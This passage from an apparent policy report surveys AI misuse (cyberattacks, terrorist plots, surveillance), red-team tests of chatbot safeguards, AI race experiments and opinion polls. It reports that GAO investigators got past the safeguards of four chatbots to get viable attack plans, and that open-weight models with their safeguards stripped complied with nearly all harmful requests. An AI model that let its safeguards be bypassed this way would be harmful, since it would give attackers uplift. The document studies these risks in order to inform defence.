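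In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The most common use was writing attack software, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Other companies have found similar attacks. Google announced in May that a criminal group had used AI to find an unknown software flaw and a way to exploit it, the first such case Google had identified. Claims Journal's *Google Says Hackers Are Pushing Innovation in AI-Enabled Hacking Operations* (2026) reports that Google blocked the attack before the group could use it on a large scale. The hackers would still have needed valid passwords, according to The Signal's *Google* (2026). Briefly's *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across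 55 Countries* reports that Amazon found an attacker who had used Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek to break into more than 600 network security devices in 55 countries.

The victims lost data, money and privacy, and the activist's search tool might put people in physical danger. But nobody is known to have died in these attacks, and none came close to a catastrophe. They are better evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many, which a catastrophic attack would also require.

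### Withholding the strongest model

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A defender mainly needs to find a flaw to repair it, whereas an attacker also has to turn it into a working attack. If Epoch AI is right, the new ability would therefore have been particularly useful to attackers, which supports Anthropic's decision. The finding also makes the benefit to the selected organisations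 less certain, although a working attack can show them which flaws to repair first.

A seven-month lead in April means that, on the old trend, models would have reached the same level in about November. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, as AISI estimated in late 2025, anyone could download a similar model by sometime between March and July 2027. The restriction gave defenders a useful but temporary advantage, which could end sooner than that because AI progress has sped up.

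On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its sibling Mythos 5, citing an alleged way to bypass their security features. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended the models for everyone. According to Guyana Inquirer, the company objected that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capability. The objection is partly commercial, but restricting one company does little for security if attackers can get the same help from another. The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic released an updated Fable in November.

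Anthropic found no one using Fable or Mythos models for malicious hacking up to August. The models' safeguards may have prevented it, but few people had access to Mythos, and Fable had been public for less than three months, including the time it was suspended. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. All the attempts failed, but they show that withholding a model also makes it a target.

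### Terrorists and school attackers

Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, have identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which someone used generative AI. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) begins with a teenager arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

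Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases worldwide, involving at least 11 AI tools and over 70 deaths. The London-based non-profit's count includes mass violence without a political motive. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025.

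The harm in these cases is certain, but AI's contribution to it is much harder to determine. The 70 deaths include all those in attacks where AI played some operational part, whether or not they would have happened without it. Al-Qaeda's followers were making bombs long before chatbots existed. More than a billion people use AI, so many attackers will have consulted it because they consult it about everything, as earlier attackers used search engines.

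The best evidence from terrorists themselves comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions used AI to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons, keep their activities secret and review past missions. ADF Magazine reports that the group had specialised units and internal training for this, and that its members used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek.

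The advice did not always help them. One faction used AI to work out how fighters could jump over trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen in a film. Eight fighters made the jump and 18 died in training, according to The Decoder. Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, though some former members said the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties.

Interviews can reveal uses of AI that a company never noticed, but the 27 former members interviewed may exaggerate or misremember, and they cannot say how many people the group would have killed without AI. Juelich's study is convincing evidence that an armed group in a poor region can make AI part of its routine, but much weaker evidence that AI has made the group more deadly.

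European officials also worry about what they call nihilistic violent extremism, which Bartjan Wegter, the European Union's counter-terrorism coordinator, describes as "violence for the sake of violence". In 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at his school after writing that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", according to Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* lists the attack, in the town of Pirkkala, as one that the perpetrator may have planned with AI.

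Most of these teenagers seem to want status in an online community, which a boy can gain with a knife and a phone. He would lose that status if nobody were left to watch, so they are not necessarily nihilists in the sense of wanting to kill everyone. But they show that people without an ideology may kill strangers, and that online groups encourage them. Nobody knows how many of these teenagers there are. Europol, the EU's police agency, keeps no statistics on them because countries define the problem differently.

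Noticing a dangerous user does not guarantee that anyone will stop him. Digital Public Square describes a shooter who allegedly planned his attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not. Reporting every violent fantasy would overwhelm the police and expose many harmless people to investigation, so a company needs some threshold for reporting, and any threshold will miss some attackers.

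### Testing the safeguards

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested how much help ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would give to investigators posing as attackers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four systems resisted at some point, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time. In under 12 hours, each system gave them information for a feasible attack, either with explosives or on the power grid. Experts helped the investigators check that the plans could work.

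GAO says the information was not new, but that AI turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving time is a form of uplift, especially if slower plots give police more chances to notice them. But GAO's investigators were capable professionals, and they did not have to obtain materials or carry out the plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that all four companies say they have improved their safeguards since. It also reports that the investigators tested each system only once, which is enough to show that a safeguard can fail but not to estimate how often.

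Tech Against Terrorism tested this more broadly and in July published ratings of 27 models based on almost 2,500 requests. The models refused 57% outright, and about a third of the responses gave help beyond what a web search would easily find. Claude and Falcon3 were the safest. In October the organisation extended the test to more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could refuse almost everything and still fail. That strict standard makes sense for a subject where one answer may be enough to cause harm, but the result does not mean that three in five models help any terrorist who asks.

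Ordinary chatbots have done badly in other tests too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN found that eight of ten popular chatbots helped users who posed as teenagers planning violence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Biosecurity experts have given The New York Times transcripts in which chatbots described how to make and spread biological weapons. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* includes the companies' reply that such answers are not enough to cause real harm. The laboratory trials give this some support, at least for beginners using 2025 models.

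### Models that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic's filters and bans would not work on an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. Two of the models in Tech Against Terrorism's July test were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Among the unmodified models, neither open-weight nor closed models were consistently safer.

Banning a user can achieve little once they have a local model. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the finished system, which runs on the service's own computers with a different model. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences had also connected his software to a model on an internal network.

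Open-weight models are approaching the hacking ability of the best closed ones, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), and underground markets sell altered models to people who cannot make their own. Developers may also be improving open models by training them on the answers of closed ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that between May and July 2026 Alibaba collected, without permission, more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to train its Qwen models, many of which have open weights. Anthropic warns that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards, though it also has a commercial reason to object, because it loses business to cheaper copies.

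Even so, restrictions seem to hinder attackers. Criminals stole customers' access to Claude, and virologists used covert services to reach it. They would have had little reason to do so if a free model were just as good. Restrictions hinder attackers less as open-weight models improve, because someone who needs only a certain level of skill can use any model that provides it, even if a better closed model exists.

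Tech Against Terrorism proposes testing open-weight models before release and tracking the distribution of altered versions. It does not want to ban the models. These measures could make dangerous models harder to find, but they would not remove copies that people already have. Fixing software vulnerabilities and screening DNA orders would still work against someone with a private model, so the time gained from restrictions is most useful if governments and companies use it to work on defences like these.

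### Who is missing from the records

A user quoted by The National (2026) complained that nobody can verify what Anthropic says about misuse. This is largely true of the biology cases, but some other cases have outside support. Microsoft independently described one of the Russian hackers' methods in July, and an investigative group tipped Anthropic off about the Russian radio operation. Anthropic has an interest in making its models look powerful, but its report also contains embarrassing admissions, such as how much of the Malian surveillance system Claude helped to build, which are easier to believe than its claims of success.

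Each company sees only its own users. Google could tell from the style of the code that criminals had used AI, but it could not say publicly which one, only that it was probably not Gemini. Anthropic could see the Yemeni group's questions but little of the wider weapons programme. A person who splits a project among several companies' AIs may look harmless to every company unless the companies share what they find.

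The people who get caught are also not a random sample. Suppose that 100 careless people and 100 careful people misuse a model, and the company catches half of the careless ones but only 2% of the careful ones. It will catch 50 careless people and 2 careful ones, so its report will make nearly all misusers look careless, although half are careful. A rise in cases is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more misuse, better detection or more people using AI.

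None of these records describes someone who wanted to kill a large part of humanity and came close with AI's help. But anyone patient enough to plan such an attack would have good reason to avoid a service that keeps his questions, so his absence from company reports is only weak evidence that he does not exist. People working for governments have less to fear from a ban, because they would lose an account but not their freedom. They appear often in the reports, and include police and intelligence officers who used Claude to watch dissidents.

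## Experiments and simulation games: do people race or hold back?

Researchers use formal models of AI races to work out when a rational rival would hold back, but people are not always rational. Researchers have therefore also studied how people behave, by paying volunteers to play simplified races and by asking people who know about AI to play the roles of governments and companies.

### A race between two volunteers

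In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

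Players also earned a small number of points each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Playing unsafe half the time halved the risk.

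Let p be that maximum risk. Two players who always play safe each expect half the prize plus 9 points from the rounds, or 59 points. Two who always play unsafe each get 50 + 18 = 68 points if nothing goes wrong, so each expects 68(1 − p). Both players expect more from playing safe together once p is above about 13%. If only one plays unsafe, that player wins and expects 121.6(1 − p) points, while the safe player gets 5.4.

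| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Only you are unsafe | Only you are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5.4 |

For players who never change course, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 13% and 51%, and a trust dilemma when p is between 51% and 92%. But players could change course, and a few unsafe moves could bring a large gain. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it.

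Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 players. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players raced more at 10%, but the researchers added that version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% at 60%. The difference in racing was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, age and sex.

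A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would race either. The rival's last move predicted this much better. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. People also often copy a rival's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which makes this result more believable.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each extra step a player was behind. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the pattern was slightly reversed. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test the effect of a rival's move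 or of falling behind, and they warn that these associations do not prove cause.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. (Fernández Domingos and Han worked on this study too.)

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
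| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it may not have played like a person. People played in many different ways, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is close to the best strategy for a pair of players given the payoffs, and it shows much more sensitivity to risk than people had.

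Some models were also given a description of their company's executive, ranging from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So a simulation in which models play rival governments may mostly reflect how the person who wrote the instructions sees governments.

Models may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The stronger models in the table may do much better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

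In races with three to five players, unsafe moves did not become steadily more common as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is only weak evidence against the idea that extra competitors make restraint harder, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

### When everyone shares the loss

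In both versions of the race, a setback hurt only a winner who had taken risks. The loser kept his small earnings no matter how many risks either player had taken. Because one player's recklessness could not ruin the other, neither study tests the claim that rivals share an interest in avoiding catastrophe.

If a setback wiped out both players, a player who raced against a safe rival would still expect 121.6(1 − p), because he already loses everything in a setback. His selfish reasons to race would be the same, so he would hold back more often only if he cared about what happened to the other player. The safe player would expect 5.4(1 − p) instead of 5.4, and so might have less reason to stay safe.

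Researchers interested in climate change have run experiments in which everyone shares the loss. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it didn't, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money too.

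At a 90% risk, each group member is left with an expected €4 if nobody pays, but a certain €20 if everyone pays a fair share. Even so, when *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated this version of the game, only about half of the groups reached the target. Most groups at the lower risks failed, but at 10% this was reasonable, since paying nothing left each player with an expected €36.

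Players do much better if they can discuss a plan and know exactly what they have to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

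When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one person had broken a pledge. When they knew only that the group needed somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to fail and the other four had at least an 80% chance of failing. Students who knew only the range pledged about as much as the others but bought only about half as many chips.

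The results differ because uncertainty about the threshold turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The group gains €2 from it, so each player wants someone else to buy it.

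Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. When the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. For AI, this suggests that governments could cooperate without agreeing on whether uncontrolled AI would kill everyone or just wreck the internet, as long as they consider both outcomes bad enough. It may matter more that nobody knows how capable AI has to be before people lose control of it, because a government can always hope that one more step will be safe.

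Better warnings help only if they are precise. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, no group avoided disaster when the threshold lay somewhere between 140 and 160, but 40% of groups did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested late warnings in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people from an Australian university into groups of six for a ten-round game and, halfway through, told some groups more about where the threshold was.

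| What the group knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| The threshold is $120 | 90% |
| It is between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| After round 5: it is between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| After round 5: it is between $108 and $132 | 70% |

With only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. The narrow warning did clearly raise payments in the second half of the game. But only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, even though that came to just $22 of each player's original $40. So a precise warning about AI might persuade governments to slow down, but not by enough to leave a margin for error.

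Inequality can also make cooperation harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and colleagues in which three players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds and three paid nothing. The three who had paid nothing were now richer, and they still paid much less once everyone could choose. Letting the players make pledges greatly increased the group's chance of success, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference. Similarly, a country that is ahead in AI might have to offer more than one that is behind.

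People would probably show less restraint with AI than they do in these experiments. No player wins a prize for taking the most dangerous action, whereas a company or government that pushes on with AI may hope to gain a great deal before disaster strikes. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that treaties create their own incentives when fear of a disaster is not enough, for example by restricting trade with countries that refuse to join.

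### Playing the United States and China

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising combines a race with a danger to everyone. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and competing AI companies. Each turn covers two years, and each team chooses policies and divides its research between making AI more capable and making it safer. Teams can keep their actions secret. Each team has its own way to win, but all of them can also lose together. A team that deploys the most advanced AI usually has to roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

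*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies almost always raced when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until the end. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the person running the game offered this choice almost every time. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

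Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and players often broke these agreements. Hurried negotiations near the end usually failed. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on treaties with rigorous verification, though even then the ending typically depended on dice rolls.

Ignorance of the danger cannot explain all this, since at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But the design of the game may explain some of it. Players know the game will soon end, so they have little reason to protect a relationship that would matter in later years. When there is a treaty, the person running the game may ask each team in secret whether it wants to comply or defect, which invites defection. The designers also wrote the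 rules so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early, so the finding that governments react too slowly is partly a result of the rules.

The three people who ran the games had also designed them, decided the results of many actions and helped to write the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly report that something was "common" rather than how often it happened. They found that the Chinese government's team usually behaved more predictably than the American one. But 35 of the games took place in Europe, the United States or Singapore and the other eight online, so this may reflect the players' ideas about China more than how its government would act.

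Running the games convinced Gruetzemacher and colleagues that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments. Such a guarantee resembles the reassurance that Brundage and Werner want Washington to offer Beijing, and it has the same drawback for people living under an autocrat.

### How far volunteers can stand in for governments

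Volunteers risk only a few pounds in these experiments, while a government that loses a race might also lose a war. Higher stakes could make leaders more careful about AI or more afraid of being second, and we can't learn which from experiments with small payments. Governments also have advisers, spies and years to negotiate. The volunteers in the two-player race couldn't talk to each other, and Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that talking helps a great deal when people know where the danger lies.

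The researchers also told players how large the risk was, or at least the range in which the threshold lay. The experiments, like the formal models, therefore leave out disagreement between governments about how dangerous AI is, and may make cooperation look easier than it is.

We therefore can't infer how likely a government is to race from the fact that volunteers chose unsafe moves 56% of the time. The effect of an uncertain threshold is more likely to apply to governments, because it follows from incentives they would also face and because it appeared among both German students and people on an Australian campus. Role-playing games are better for discovering moves nobody had thought of than for estimating how often governments would make them.

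None of these experiments with paid volunteers combined a prize for winning with a disaster that strikes everyone. Researchers could add such a disaster to Fernández Domingos and Han's race quite cheaply. Players in that race saw each other's moves after every round. If some pairs instead saw them several rounds later, the experiment would also test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that secrecy undermines restraint.

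## Surveys and forecasts: what experts and the public expect and want

The researchers told players in the racing experiments how great the danger was, but governments, companies and voters have to judge it for themselves. Surveys can show whether people fear misuse more than loss of control, and whether people in rival countries have the same worries, but not whether their judgements are right.

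### What 272 experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

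For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

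| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | About 17% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" include deception, weapons design and an AI's ability to spread copies of itself. The harm could come from a criminal, a misaligned AI or an accident, so someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears uncontrolled AI could both rate this risk highly. Comparing misaligned AI with weapons and cyberattacks is more useful, because that category requires a person to use the AI. Experts rated weapons and cyberattacks only slightly higher, and the uncertainty range for that rating, 15% to 27.5%, includes the figure for misaligned AI. The two groups of experts also differed, since between 34 and 163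 people rated each risk.

All the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralised power with 23.5%. Even the leading risk got only about twice the 12.5% expected if the experts had chosen at random.

The experts agreed much more about who should deal with the risks. Most put the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues counted a responsibility rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts gave the middle answer on a five-point scale and at least 90% were within one point of it. The study set no such threshold for the severity of harm, and the experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed especially widely about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and centralised power, which have little precedent.

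The percentages also look more alarming than they are. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which is about ten times the damage from NotPetya. "Centralised power" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a dictatorship. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody took new measures. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%, but many of them would probably happen together or not at all.

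Some of the experts had volunteered for a survey about AI risks, so they may worry more than their colleagues. Also, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, so the study provides little evidence of what experts in China think.

### Researchers and forecasters on extinction

AI researchers as a whole are divided too. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues relied on this survey, among others, for their model.

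That survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, also found that 73% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share about authoritarian rulers using it to control their people. Fewer were that concerned about an AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

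People with a record of accurate forecasts, known as superforecasters, tend to give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at about 3%, while superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Their record is a reason to listen to them, but they earned it on ordinary events that happen often enough for forecasts to be checked, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

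In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because how people build AI can change the odds. So a forecast of disaster may turn out wrong because it persuaded people to prevent the disaster.

### Forecasts of a human-caused outbreak

Forecasters can at least be tested on an experiment that is about to end. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial. In that trial, AI did not raise the share of novices who finished the core laboratory tasks.

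All three groups overestimated how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them. The median virologist predicted that 30% would finish without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The institute also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

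Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell to 0.2%. This is a small change given that the results surprised most of them, but it makes sense if they thought novices with chatbots accounted for only a little of the danger.

The forecasters expected a different result to matter more. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a doubling of the risk. If half of the novices finished, it would rise to 1.3%.

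The risk might rise less than the uplift because novices' use of AI would not affect every cause of an outbreak. If a fivefold uplift made outbreaks caused by novices five times as likely and changed nothing else, the total risk would double only if novices had accounted for a quarter of it before. But the forecasters did not have to explain their answers this way. They may also have thought a world with such capable models would be more dangerous for other reasons, so the doubling is not an estimate of the effect of uplift alone.

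They generally did not expect such a large effect soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would finish in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. This is somewhat reassuring, but Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5% over five years, far below the 21% that Saeri's experts gave for weapons and cyberattacks. The two figures measure different risks, since the 21% covers every kind of weapon and includes cyberattacks that only cost money. Even so, a government might form a very different idea of the danger depending on which group advised it.

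### What Americans say they want

In October 2025, AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and religious leaders signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, reports that the public generally agreed in a poll published at the same time by the Future of Life Institute. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans agreed, and say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this.

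The 64% of the institute's 2,000 adult respondents includes people who think nobody should ever build superintelligence. The institute campaigns for this cause, so it had a reason to want a high figure. People also readily agree that a dangerous technology should be made safe first if the question does not mention the possible downsides of waiting.

Several polls have asked whether AI is developing too fast. The most recent is by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, which questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

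Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same result for February, 63%. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Of those who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly". The two headline figures therefore don't show that opinion hardly moved between February and September. A YouGov poll (2026) in late May and early June also found that majorities in every party and age group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

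About 8 in 10 Americans also told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents can call every goal important, so polls that make them choose show more clearly how much they would give up for safety.

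In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not mention falling behind. The result was much closer in a September 2026 poll for Politico that did mention it, where 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer and 37% would take risks to keep its lead. On a separate question, 48% supported a pause in developing more advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue.

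In the same poll, 78% saw some risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% thought this almost certain. These results were reported by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency that may be inclined to publicize American alarm. The company Public First ran the poll online from 13 to 15 September, just after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, so some of the alarm may have been temporary. People who really thought extinction almost certain would presumably want to stop building AI whatever the sacrifice, but we can't learn from polls how many of them have changed what they do or how they vote.

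None of these polls asked Americans to compare the risk of losing control of AI with the risk of terrorists or dictators using it. The polls are therefore better evidence that people want AI kept under control than of how they rank these dangers.

### China and other countries

People in China are more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Both groups got the same question, but Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that 69% think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but it does not name the survey, so the figure deserves less weight.

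People can be optimistic about AI products and still want AI kept under control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of doom feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. It suggests that Beijing might deal with a rogue AI by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. People who trust the state to do this may want control as much as Americans do, but see little reason to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese officials are more concerned, and have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry American researchers.

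Public First polled 18,000 people in 15 countries. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but that they trusted China less. The poll did not measure fear of AI itself. If Americans also think China is ahead, they may be less willing to accept a slowdown before the United States catches up.

No survey mentioned here asked people in both the United States and China whether they feared losing control of AI or would accept a slower pace to prevent it. So there is good evidence that Americans want AI kept under control, but only indirect evidence that the Chinese public does. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

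Public opinion matters less in China because its leaders don't have to win competitive elections. They may still worry about unrest, for instance if AI puts many people out of work, but fear of superintelligence is unlikely to cause mass protests. Whether China would join an agreement therefore depends mainly on what a small number of officials believe, and pollsters can't survey them. Elected leaders can ignore polls too. President Trump has resisted a slowdown even though most voters think AI is moving too fast, and neither party would gain much by opposing him if voters care more about prices and jobs.

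### The call to pace the frontier

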